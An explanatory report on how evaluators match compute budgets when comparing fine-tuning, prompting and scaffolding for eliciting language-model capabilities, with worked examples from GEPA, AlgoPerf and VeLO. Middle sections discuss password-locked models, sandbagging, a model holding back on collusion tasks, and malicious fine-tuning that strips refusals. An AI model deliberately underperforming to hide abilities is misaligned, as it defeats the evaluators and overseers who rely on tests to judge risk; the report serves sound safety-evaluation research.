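# Matching compute budgets when comparing fine-tuning with prompting and scaffolding

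## The methods compared and the units in which their cost is counted

Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, by any method. The models here are large language models, which read and write text in small pieces called tokens. A model often does worse on a plain question than it would with worked examples, tools or further training. An evaluator who asks only the plain question may conclude that the model lacks an ability it has. That is a serious mistake in a safety test, because later users may try harder to draw out that ability.

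Evaluators define elicitation differently. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists techniques such as prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and groups of models that criticise one another, but it does not list fine-tuning. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, asks in its guidelines for at least basic fine-tuning together with the best available scaffolding and tools. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* puts prompting and scaffolding in one category and fine-tuning for a specific capability in another. To find out which method elicits the most capability from a model, evaluators have to decide how much of each to use and what unit to measure it in.

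### Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding

Fine-tuning trains a model further, changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate demonstrations, so it requires worked answers and processor time. It can work with very few demonstrations. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. On tasks that call for a long written answer, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the skill. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, recovery took a few hundred. When the demonstrations were often wrong, the recovered performance was lower, however many the researchers supplied.

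Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrations with a score. The model attempts a task, a program or a judge grades the attempt, and training makes well-graded behaviour more likely. One complete attempt and its scoring is called a rollout. The method needs a reliable grader and many rollouts. A reinforcement-learning experiment in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 rollouts. According to the article, reinforcement learning needs so many because a single grade at the end of an attempt carries about one bit of information, whereas a demonstration gives the model something to learn from at every token.

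Both kinds of training can use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead of updating every weight. For each weight matrix *W*, the trainer freezes *W* and adds a correction to get *W*′ = *W* + γ*BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices with far fewer entries than *W* and γ is a fixed scaling constant. The adapter is saved as a small file, and one server can hold many adapters for the same base model. Thinking Machines found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store. In reinforcement learning, even adapters of the smallest possible size matched full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the same model, because the trainer must keep gradients and other working values in memory for every weight.

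Prompting changes only the text given to the model. Writing that text by hand takes hours of a person's attention but little computing. Few-shot prompting adds worked examples to the text, so it needs labelled data and lengthens every query. In automated search, software proposes prompts, scores them on labelled tasks and keeps the best. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, ran such searches with DSPy, a framework for building and optimising prompts, on HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia pages. One of their searches used 50 training questions to find candidate examples and another 50 to choose among them. The resulting prompts, with up to eight examples each, produced substantially more accurate answers than the unoptimised ones but cost more per question.

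Scaffolding is software around an unchanged model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or several cooperating calls. The product is a program, which takes engineering time to build and extra model calls to run. Running costs vary widely between scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues compared published coding agents with a simple one of their own, which called the model up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until its code passed the example tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, they found no significant difference in accuracy between this loop and the best published agent. LATS, one of the published agents, cost over 50 times as much to run as the loop.

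The three families overlap somewhat. Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* sorts the same techniques into five groups, one of which is generating several solutions and choosing one, which this report counts as scaffolding. The underlying paper of the same title (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts all five on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the amount of extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. This scale measures how much a technique improves performance, but not the compute it uses, which is the quantity a matched budget has to hold equal.

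The methods can also be combined, since a fine-tuned model can run inside a scaffold and read an optimised prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning alone gives no estimate of what tools or scaffolds would add. Comparing the methods is therefore a way to decide where to put limited effort, and the best attainable score may well come from using all of them.

### Preparation cost and per-query cost

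Preparation cost is the one-off cost of producing a fine-tuned model, a prompt or a scaffold before the final test. Per-query cost is the cost of answering one question after preparation. Kapoor and colleagues call these "fixed" and "variable" cost, and show that an evaluator can trade one for the other. When they searched for prompts that were short as well as accurate, the per-query cost with GPT-3.5 fell by 53% compared with the standard DSPy prompts, at similar accuracy, and with Llama-3-70B it fell by 41%. The longer search lowers the total cost only if enough questions follow.

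The families divide their compute differently between preparation and answering questions. Fine-tuning uses nearly all of its compute in preparation, and the finished model uses about as much per question as the original. A retry loop takes almost no compute to build but makes up to five calls per question. Few-shot prompting falls in between.

*Maestro* (2025), on the automatic design of agents, writes the two as separate constraints. The designer looks for the structure and settings that maximise the expected score, subject to

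- expected cost per run ≤ κ
- resources spent on training and experimentation ≤ *B*

An evaluator can fix either κ or *B* and let the other vary, so two studies can both report a matched budget after fixing different quantities.

Studies of agents and of reasoning at answer time usually match methods on cost per query. According to METR's (2026) survey of capability metrics, evaluations typically report each agent's score at one chosen level of spending. The developers of SWE-Agent, a scaffold for repairing software, capped each run at $4. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compares agents with repeated independent attempts on competitive programming problems, under the same limits on cost and number of queries, and derives a rule for choosing between them. If one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a budget *C* allows *C*/*c* attempts, which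 all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^(*C*/*c*). The evaluator minimizes this probability by picking the solver with the lowest ln(1 − *p*)/*c*.

A solver that costs $1 and succeeds 20% of the time scores −0.22 on this rule, and one that costs $4 and succeeds half the time scores −0.17. The cheaper solver is better because four attempts with it, which also cost $4, have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 50% for one attempt with the other. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that someone can recognise a correct answer. It also omits the cost of building either solver, which matters little when both are thin wrappers around the same model. If one were a fine-tuned model, the cost of training it would be left out of the comparison.

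A comparison that includes fine-tuning therefore also needs a limit on preparation. One common limit is the elapsed time of a reference run, the run whose measured resource use sets the budget for the other methods.

### Eight units

An evaluator can count either kind of cost in any of several units.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Elapsed real time from the start of a run to its end | How many machines were running, and how hard they worked |
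| GPU-hours | Wall-clock hours multiplied by the number of GPUs (the processors that run these models) in use | Differences in speed between GPUs, and capacity that stood idle |
| FLOPs | The arithmetic operations that a computation performs | Waiting, moving data through memory, and every cost other than arithmetic |
| Tokens | The pieces of text that a model reads and writes | The size of the model, and the different costs of reading and writing |
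| Rollouts | Complete, scored attempts at a task | The length of each attempt, and any training that follows it |
| Money | What someone paid, or what a price list implies | Work that nobody billed, and the amount of computing behind a price |
| Labelled examples | Tasks that come with a known answer or demonstration | How often a method reuses each one, and the computing spent on it |
| Human hours | Time that people spend writing prompts, code and labels | Their skill, and all machine costs |

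Counts in these units can move in opposite directions even within a single method. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Share More, Search Less*, ran 64 parallel attempts at each competition mathematics problem, with notes shared between attempts. By changing only the threshold at which sharing stops, they cut the time per problem on one benchmark from 482 to 395 seconds. Token use rose slightly, from 1.52 to 1.54 million. Every run used eight GPUs, so GPU-hours fell too, but an evaluator counting only tokens would have seen no saving.

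AISI usually caps agents by number of tokens. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated time horizon of frontier models on its cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, at which models succeed 80% of the time. An agent can use the same token allowance for one long attempt or several short ones, and the token count does not show which.

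Tokens also differ in price. *EnvOpt* (2026), which uses one AI agent to cut the running costs of another, lists these prices per million tokens for a small model, gpt-5.6-luna: $0.20 for input, $0.02 for input the provider has cached from an earlier call, and $1.20 for output. An output token therefore costs 60 times as much as a cached input token. A change that shortens an agent's run can raise its cost if it prevents the cache from being reused, and *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) warns more generally that cutting tokens or tool calls does not guarantee a lower total cost. The dollar costs in *EnvOpt* are conversions rather than billed amounts, because its agents ran on a subscription.

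Kapoor and colleagues recommend measuring cost in dollars for people choosing a product, because cost is what those people care about. They advise against dollars in scientific comparisons of models, because prices fall over time and large firms get better ones. Substitutes for dollars can mislead a buyer. Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 13B have about the same number of active parameters, the weights that a model uses for each token, yet in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral. A laboratory comparing training methods on its own hardware has better reason to count GPU-hours or FLOPs than dollars.

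METR holds that expenditure should ideally count every cost, including the experiments an agent runs along the way. No single machine-side unit in the table covers every cost. Money comes closest, provided someone prices the labels and the human hours.

### The 2N and 6N approximations

One practical advantage of FLOPs is that an evaluator can estimate them without measuring anything. For a model with *N* parameters (weights), processing one token takes about 2*N* FLOPs at inference, when the model is answering, and about 6*N* during training.

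When a token passes through the model, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes 2*N* operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which does two such multiply-adds per weight, one to carry the error signal back to the previous layer and one to calculate how the weight should change. The backward pass therefore adds 4*N* operations, and training takes three times as much computation per token as inference. Fine-tuning on one million tokens takes about as much arithmetic as processing or generating three million. If training passes over the same demonstrations ten times, each token counts ten times.

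Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token, because the model must generate the rollout, at 2*N* FLOPs per token, and then train on it, at 6*N*. The total is about 8*N*, not including the compute for scoring.

The factor of three does not hold for low-rank adapters. The original weights stay frozen, so the trainer skips computing their gradients, which leaves about 4*N* operations per token. For one square matrix with *d* rows and columns, Thinking Machines counts 3*d*² multiply-adds per token for full fine-tuning and 2*d*² + 6*dr* for an adapter of rank *r* (the width of its thin matrices). The ratio is 2/3 + 2*r*/*d*. For *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 32, the adapter has 1.6% as many parameters as the matrix but needs 68% of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, notes that in practice, too, the number of trainable parameters can fall much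 more than time per step or peak memory.

Long contexts cause a different error because both approximations count only work done with weights. The model also compares each token with every earlier one, an operation called attention, and that work grows with the length of the text. Take a model with 8 billion parameters in 32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide. Attention takes about 4 × 4,096 × 32 FLOPs for every earlier token, so around the 30,000th token it matches the 16 billion FLOPs that the weights require. For later tokens, 2*N* leaves out more than half of the compute. An agent with a long history can easily reach that length while the demonstrations used for fine-tuning stay short, and then a training token no longer takes three times as much compute as an inference token. Long training texts also shrink the adapter's advantage, since freezing weights saves no compute on attention. For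 agents, caching can cause the opposite error, because a token counter may include old text at every call even though a model that keeps its earlier results in memory does not process that text again.

Suppose one team trains an adapter and another runs an automated prompt search on the same model, each for three hours on eight GPUs. Both have used 24 GPU-hours. The training run processes many tokens at once and may perform several times as much arithmetic as the search, which spends much of its time generating answers one token at a time. The search may have needed 100 labelled questions and the training run 10,000. The winning prompt may also be long, which would add compute to every later query. If the teams report only that their methods "had the same budget", readers can't tell which of these quantities they matched.

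## Why evaluators equalise budgets, and when they should not

Evaluators match compute budgets to rule out the possibility that one method scored higher only because it used more compute. This is a good reason when they want to compare methods, but a poor one when they want to find out how dangerous a model could be.

### The argument for matching

Evaluators equalise budgets partly because more search usually raises a score. Suppose an evaluator draws candidate prompts at random and keeps the best one, and the candidates' accuracy is normally distributed with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 10 candidates will average about 67.7%, and the best of 100 about 72.5%. Two teams using the same method, one with 10 candidates and the other with 100, would therefore report results almost five points apart on average.

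At their default settings, methods spend very different amounts, as the 50-fold difference in running cost between LATS and a simple retry loop showed. A gap between their scores can therefore come from the method, the spending, or both. Giving each method the same budget rules out spending as an explanation, at least in the unit the evaluator matched. If the methods also had similar data and were run with similar care, the remaining gap reflects the methods themselves.

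Extra compute explains many published gains. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared other researchers' elaborate reasoning strategies with self-consistency, a simple baseline that samples several step-by-step answers and takes the most common one. With comparable compute, the baseline frequently beat the elaborate strategies. Some of those strategies, including debates between several copies of a model, could get worse with more compute.

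More search usually, but not always, raises scores, and the gains may level off. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) varied the compute for several reasoning strategies. Scores rose with compute, but the simpler strategies reached a ceiling that more sophisticated ones could pass. The experiments covered few models and datasets. If the pattern is general, matching at a small budget will tend to favour the simple strategy, and matching at a large budget will tend to favour the sophisticated one. Both comparisons would be fair, but each result would hold only for the budget tested.

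*ReasonLab* (2026), which tested prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions, found one large gain when explicit reasoning was switched on, then little further gain across a wide range of larger reasoning budgets. At the medium setting, models used on average only 7% to 20% of their available reasoning tokens, so giving them equal budgets did not mean they used the same number of tokens.

### Three purposes of a comparison

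An evaluator may want to know which method gets more out of a unit of resource, how capable the model is at most, or what a particular actor could get out of it. Write *S*(*m*, *b*) for the score that method *m* reaches with budget *b*. The three quantities are then:

- efficiency: *S*(*A*, *b*) compared with *S*(*B*, *b*) at the same *b*, preferably for several values of *b*
- maximum capability: the highest *S*(*m*, *b*) over all methods, combinations of methods and budgets
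- an actor's reach: the highest *S*(*m*, *b*) over the methods that the actor can use, with *b* no larger than the actor's own budget

Equal budgets suit the efficiency question but can mislead on the others. Suppose prompt search scores 50% after 2 GPU-hours and 55% after 40, while fine-tuning scores 30% after 2 and 80% after 40. A comparison at 2 GPU-hours correctly favours prompt search for that budget. But if the evaluator reports 50% as the model's capability, the figure is at least 30 points too low. An attacker with 40 GPU-hours and suitable training data could reach 80%, while one with the same hardware but no data might get no further than 55%.

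Safety testers mostly care about maximum capability. AISI introduces its protocol by saying that evaluators need to test models "at the upper limit of their abilities". To do that, they should run each method until more compute stops helping, then try the methods together. A shared cap based on the method that used the least compute would stop the others too early.

However, the search for a maximum has no natural end. With enough further training a model learns new things, and its score then reflects the training as much as the original model. Greenblatt and colleagues set aside very large fine-tuning runs for this reason. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of parameters that training may change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training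 thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Such a small number of parameters can store little new knowledge, which suggests that the original model already had much of the ability. The paper proposes the relationship between parameters trained and gap recovered as a possible way to tell elicitation from teaching.

METR takes a more practical approach. Its guidelines aim to measure what an actor might reach with "moderate amounts of elicitation effort", without making the evaluator do all of that work in advance. The evaluator does some basic elicitation, examines the remaining failures, and treats them differently if more work would easily fix them. An example protocol from METR (2024) tells evaluators to do their elicitation on a separate development set, then run each test task with a token budget appropriate to it. This budget is meant to give the model a fair chance at the task, not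 to equalise conditions between rival methods.

### Low and high elicitation of the same model

Serious effort can produce much higher scores than modest effort. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and capped every run at 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of human-checked software-repair tasks. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Both scores are dated because the model was released in 2024, but the gap between them is still useful evidence of how much effort can matter.

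Several things contributed to the winning scaffold's lead over the simple one. The best scaffolds typically give a model more freedom to act and more compute at answer time, and they often include prompts written for the particular benchmark. To find out whether the winning scaffold was well designed, an evaluator would have to rerun the simple one with the same compute. But the leaderboard already showed whether the model could fix most of these bugs, and relying on the capped run would have led to the wrong answer.

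Pimpale and colleagues made both a low-elicitation and a high-elicitation forecast. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from their own scaffold, which made the models comparable. The high-elicitation forecast added the best public results, which were closer to the true frontier but came from scaffolds that differed between models. For January 2026, they predicted 54% and 87% respectively on SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. They thought the gap was probably smaller on Cybench because people had put far less effort into eliciting performance on it. A narrow gap between low and high estimates may therefore mean only that little effort has gone into elicitation.

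### What studies of hidden capabilities held equal

Nobody knows the highest score an ordinary model could reach, so researchers can't tell how close an elicitation method has come to it. They can avoid this problem by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and measuring how much of it each method recovers.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested password-locked models, using the score with the password as the ceiling. The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters on writing code, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code. In the supervised runs, the researchers varied the number of demonstrations while keeping the amount of training within a fixed range. With *k* demonstrations, where *k* was below 256, they trained for 256/*k*, 512/*k* or 1,024/*k* passes and reported the best of the three. A single demonstration could go through the model 1,024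 times, and each of 64 demonstrations up to 16 times. The finding that one demonstration is often enough therefore concerns scarce data and does not show that training on it once would be enough.

For reinforcement learning, Greenblatt and colleagues counted attempts instead. Expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a model on the best of its own answers, ran for 50 rounds of 640 attempts, or 32,000 in all. Iterated DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, made 26,400 attempts over 12 rounds. They plot accuracy against the number of attempts generated and scored, so readers can compare the methods at equal numbers of attempts. Both methods recovered most of the hidden skill in writing and criticising code, as long as the locked model still produced some good answers to learn from. They did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model that was very bad at it.

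The study matched neither data nor compute between supervised runs, which took about 1 GPU-hour, and reinforcement-learning runs, which took about 3. This doesn't weaken its conclusion, because the question was whether fine-tuning can recover a hidden skill at all, but it does mean the results don't show that supervised training is more efficient. The study also can't be used to compare prompting with fine-tuning, because the researchers made no special effort to build locks that resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's training), and they call their models a poor fit for evaluating jailbreaks.

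Hofstätter and colleagues compared the families directly in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), using password-locked models and a harder version with an extra defence called circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing whenever the password is missing. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but activation steering, which edits the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, could not. In code generation, only fine-tuning worked. The summary does not include how much data, compute or time each technique received, so it cannot be used to rank them at equal budgets.

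Le and colleagues suspected that steering had failed because of the way researchers had applied it. The earlier form added a fixed vector to the model's activations. Reference-grafting sets the activations to a target value along one direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + τ*v*

Here *h* is the activation vector, *v* is a unit vector pointing from underperforming runs towards honest ones, and τ is the average position of the honest runs along *v*. The middle term removes the activation's current component along *v*, and the last term replaces it with τ.

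They made this edit at five layers in each of eleven password-locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and tested the models on school science questions. Averaged by model, the edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy, while fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. (A figure above 100% means that the treated model did slightly better than the unlocked one.) On the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, grafting recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. Grafting failed on a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built themselves, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% on that model. For multiple-choice questions, the verdict on steering depended heavily on which version of steering the researchers had tried, and an equal compute budget would not have revealed this.

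The word "matches" in the paper's title refers to scores. Grafting used about 40 pairs of honest and underperforming runs, though two to five pairs were enough. It needs no correct answers or weight updates, so it very likely takes less compute than fine-tuning, but Le and colleagues give no training budget for the fine-tuning runs. Both methods also scored so close to the ceiling on most models that it is hard to tell them apart by score.

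GPU-hours also don't account for the information available to each method. Le and colleagues used the password to record honest runs of a password-locked model, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had to fine-tune without it. In a test without the password, grafting recovered only about 28% of the gap. An evaluator who suspects a real model of underperforming has no password, and would first have to find another source of honest behaviour.

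### When elicitation bounds risk

Recovering an ability that researchers hid is encouraging, but it does not prove that the same procedure would expose a model that hides an ability of its own accord. Redwood Research sets out what a developer would have to argue. If the developer relies on prompting, it must list the ways in which the model might underperform, show that training the model to be helpful on every request removes most of them, and show that the rest are unlikely. If it relies on fine-tuning, it must show that the training tasks provoke the same underperformance as the test tasks, that the training signal penalises it, and that training removes it.

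Giving prompting and fine-tuning equal compute solves none of these problems, and a larger budget helps with only some of them. If a developer can afford only a handful of demonstrations, there may be too little training data to remove the behaviour, and paying for more could solve the problem. But if human graders cannot tell the model's best work from its second best, more GPU-hours will not improve the signal. The procedure can also fail because of the choice of tasks. In an example from Redwood Research, ten dangerous tasks are split at random into five for training and five for testing. A model that holds back only on collusion with other models may keep doing so if that task falls in the test set.

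For misuse by people, Redwood Research proposes a simpler condition, that the testers must be more capable than the adversaries they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more labour and skill than all likely lone-wolf terrorists combined, but it does not have more than the whole community that works on open models. The condition also assumes that the model and its surroundings stay fixed. When fine-tuning and scaffolding improve, a developer can repeat the tests and, if the results get worse, withdraw a model that is still on its own secure servers. It cannot withdraw a model after publishing the weights, so the budget for testing such a model should leave some margin for methods that do not exist yet.

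### Budgets set by an assumed attacker

OpenAI faced this problem with gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that testing should cover a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify a model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe a party with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a compute budget of, for example, "7 figures USD in GPU hours". This party cannot train a comparable model from scratch.

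That amount is rough, since seven figures can mean anything from $1 million to just under $10 million, and it is the imagined attacker's budget, not a measured total for OpenAI's own runs. It is still far more than academic studies use. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million would buy 500,000 GPU-hours, while all the training runs in the password-locking study together took about 4,000.

Wallace and colleagues put most of their effort into reinforcement learning on the larger model, with a web browser for biology and a command line for hacking competitions. On the hacking tasks they also tried supervised fine-tuning, a scaffold that picked the best of several possible next steps, and repeated attempts, but none of these raised scores by more than four percentage points. This uneven split of effort would be unfair in a comparison of the methods' efficiency, but it is sensible for estimating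 a worst case, because an attacker would also drop what does not work. However, testers may give up on a method too soon, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate scaffolds or specialised security software might have helped.

The trained model improved substantially on many of the biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On the hardest hacking competitions its gain was within the margin of error. Overall it still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model of the time, and OpenAI concluded that it did not reach the "High" level of risk in either field.

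The rival open models in the study received no such training, and Wallace and colleagues say their study therefore underestimates what those models could do at worst. Because the mismatch favours gpt-oss, a higher score for a rival is more convincing than it would have been with equal training. When gpt-oss scored higher, the extra training may explain the lead, and the comparison probably overstates how much its release added to the danger from models already available. For a decision about release, overstating the added danger is a safer error than understating it.

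Attackers also have limits other than compute. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the success rate over repeated attempts that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. A well-funded group searching published source code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but a group trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably could not, because each failure risks detection.

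*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) lets the assumed attacker divide a fixed compute budget between improving an agent beforehand and running it. Plotting performance against compute for each way of improving the agent shows which is best at any budget, so the result does not depend on a single guess about how much compute the attacker has. On a set of hacking exercises, refining the prompt over successive attempts was more effective than repeatedly sampling with the same prompt. An evaluator who tested only repeated sampling would have underestimated this attacker, even with the right budget.

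## How a budget is derived from a reference run

When no attacker or customer supplies a budget, an evaluator can derive one from a reference run of one of the methods. The best-documented examples come from research on prompt optimisation and training algorithms, but a safety tester would follow the same steps.

### The procedure

1. Choose the reference method. The cap will suit this method better than any other, because it is the only one certain to finish in time. The inventors of a new method can therefore help it by choosing a reference that stops at a convenient point. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, warn of a conflict of interest when the researchers who propose an algorithm also control the baselines, since their paper is usually the main evidence for it.

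2. Fix its settings and hardware. The number of training passes, the size of the search, the batch size and the number of GPUs all affect how much the run uses. An evaluator who settles them after seeing how the other methods perform can make the cap as long or as short as they like.

3. Run it. The same code can take different times on different days, because of slow disks, network traffic or other jobs on the machine. A single run gives no idea of this spread. With several runs, the evaluator can base the cap on the median and report the range.

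4. Record what it used. It is worth logging several units, since nobody can work out GPU-hours later from a log that holds only rollouts. The record should include crashed runs and the trial runs that led to the final settings, or state that it leaves them out. If a team trained six times and logs only the last run, the cap will be about a sixth of what the method really cost.

5. Convert the record into a cap. The evaluator may match the reference exactly or allow some margin, and should say which. Converting from one unit or machine to another requires a measured rate, such as seconds per training step, and if that rate is 5% too high, the cap will be too.

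6. Run the other methods under the cap. Most methods work in chunks, such as a training step or a round of search, so they stop slightly early or slightly late. The evaluator should report what each method used and not assume that it equals the cap.

7. Score the results on tasks that no method saw during preparation. Each method may have produced several versions by the deadline, so the evaluator needs a rule, fixed beforehand, for which one to score. A team that scores every version on the test tasks and reports the best has given its method an unfair advantage.

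### GEPA's cap in rollouts

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) took its budget cap from MIPROv2, a rival prompt optimiser. GEPA runs a system on a few tasks, then has a language model rewrite one of the system's prompts using the transcripts and the grader's comments. It keeps the new prompt if the score improves. MIPROv2 searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples, using a statistical model to predict which combinations are promising.

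MIPROv2 has no fixed number of rollouts. At its "heavy" setting it proposes 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples, but the total also depends on how many attempts it takes to find successful examples, how many prompts the system contains and how large the validation set is. Agrawal and colleagues therefore recorded how many rollouts MIPROv2 used on each benchmark and capped GEPA at that number. The counts ranged from 2,270 on PUPA, which tests whether a system can use an outside model without leaking private details, to 6,926 on HoVer, which involves checking claims against several Wikipedia articles. A single cap of 5,000 would have given GEPA more than twice MIPROv2's rollouts on PUPA and far fewer than MIPROv2's on HoVer.

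Agrawal and colleagues matched the budgets approximately, and report that the two methods' totals always differed by less than 10.15%. GEPA used 7,051 rollouts on HoVer and 2,426 on PUPA, or 1.8% and 6.9% more than MIPROv2. This small excess favours GEPA, the new method. One likely reason for it is that GEPA checks its budget only between rounds, and a round that produces a promising prompt ends with a test on the whole validation set, which has 300 tasks for HoVer.

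GEPA used 1,839 rollouts on two mathematics benchmarks, 19% below the lowest figure given for MIPROv2. This seems inconsistent with a maximum difference of 10.15%. The stated range for MIPROv2 may cover only the other four benchmarks, for which the paper plots scores against rollouts.

GEPA chose its own reference run, which is the situation Dahl and colleagues warn about. This is somewhat less worrying here because five people worked on both GEPA and MIPROv2 and knew how to run MIPROv2. GEPA also used one of MIPROv2's standard settings, so it did not pick the length of the run directly.

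Agrawal and colleagues capped only rollouts, so their limit does not cover the calls in which a model reads transcripts and rewrites prompts. Dollar costs give a rough check on how much those calls matter. With the commercial model GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA cost $86 across the six benchmarks and MIPROv2 cost $76. This 13% difference is too small to suggest that GEPA had a large hidden advantage in that experiment. The gap could be much larger under the same rollout cap if a more expensive model did the rewriting.

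### AlgoPerf's limits in seconds

Dahl and colleagues' AlgoPerf benchmark compares training algorithms, the rules for updating a network's weights. It has eight main tasks, called workloads, such as classifying images and transcribing speech. Each entrant trains on a server with eight V100 GPUs, and the benchmark measures the time to reach a target error. An entrant that doesn't reach the target within the time limit gets an infinite time for that workload.

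The organisers started from the resources they had, aiming to keep the time limits for all eight workloads to about 100 hours in total. They used preliminary experiments and published results to divide the hours among the workloads. To set the target errors, they ran four standard algorithms for three-quarters of each limit. The remaining quarter lets entrants be somewhat slow on one workload if they are fast on others.

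During this stage the organisers counted training steps instead of seconds, because the four algorithms take almost the same time per step. They then converted steps to seconds by timing the algorithm that had set the target. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, that was Heavy Ball, a simple method based on momentum. Heavy Ball took 63,008 seconds, or 17.5 hours, to run the full allowance of 186,667 steps, and that time became the limit. The target-setting runs had used 140,000 steps, three-quarters of the full allowance. The eight final limits total 116 hours, somewhat more than the original aim.

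The organisers estimated the timings by running each algorithm for 20% of the steps, scaling up the result and averaging two such runs on two machines. They did not report how much the runs differed. They acknowledged some noise, but considered an error below about 1% of the limit unlikely to affect the results much.

The choice of reference algorithm could make a bigger difference than that. On the Criteo workload, which predicts clicks on advertisements, the reference was NadamW, and its time of 7,703 seconds became the limit. Heavy Ball took 7,042 seconds for the same number of steps, so using it as the reference would have made the limit 9% shorter. Using SAM as the reference for ResNet-50 would have nearly doubled that workload's limit, because SAM does extra calculations at every step and took 117,997 seconds.

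Each limit covers one training run and excludes the search for the reference settings, in which the organisers tried 200 configurations of each of the four algorithms, or 800 runs per workload. The organisers acknowledge this and note that their procedure would break the benchmark's rules, which allow entrants only 20 trials per workload in each round of tuning.

### VeLO and the conversion to other hardware

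A time limit in seconds applies only to the hardware it was measured on. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues tested VeLO, a training algorithm that is itself a neural network and took over 4,000 TPU-months to train (TPUs are Google's AI processors). They wanted to use AlgoPerf's time limits, but those were set for eight V100 GPUs, and they had one or two A100s per run.

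For each of four workloads, they ran the algorithm that had defined AlgoPerf's limit for about 5% of its steps on their own machine. They then scaled the limit by the ratio of the times per step:

new limit = old limit × (new seconds per step ÷ old seconds per step)

| Workload | Seconds per step, eight V100s | Seconds per step, A100s | Old limit (s) | New limit (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.722 | 1.068 (one GPU) | 7,703 | 11,387 |
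| FastMRI | 0.232 | 0.270 (two GPUs) | 8,859 | 10,308 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.338 | 0.438 (two GPUs) | 63,008 | 81,783 |
| OGBG | 0.231 | 0.186 (one GPU) | 18,477 | 14,859 |

The old limit is the number of reference steps multiplied by the old time per step, so the old time per step cancels and the new limit is the same number of steps multiplied by the new time per step. The conversion preserves the number of steps the reference algorithm can take but not the GPU-hours, which fell from 17.1 to 3.2 on Criteo.

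Because only the step count carries over, an error in it changes the new limit by the same proportion. For FastMRI, which reconstructs medical scans, Rezk and colleagues list 38,189 steps, whereas Dahl and colleagues give 36,189. The higher figure looks like a copying error. With the lower figure, the limit would have been about 9,770 seconds, so the one they used was about 5.5% too long. Every algorithm in their study had the same extra time, so comparisons within the study are less affected, but its FastMRI times are harder to compare with AlgoPerf's.

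Estimates from short timing runs can also be wrong. VeLO requires the total number of steps in advance, so Rezk and colleagues used short runs to estimate how many would fit within each limit. The estimates were too high on all four workloads. The error was between 1% and 2.5% on three of them, but on OGBG, which involves predicting properties of molecules, they expected 79,460 steps and the first full run completed 74,972, nearly 6% fewer. They used the observed step counts for the remaining runs. The AlgoPerf limits come from the same kind of extrapolation, though from a longer sample.

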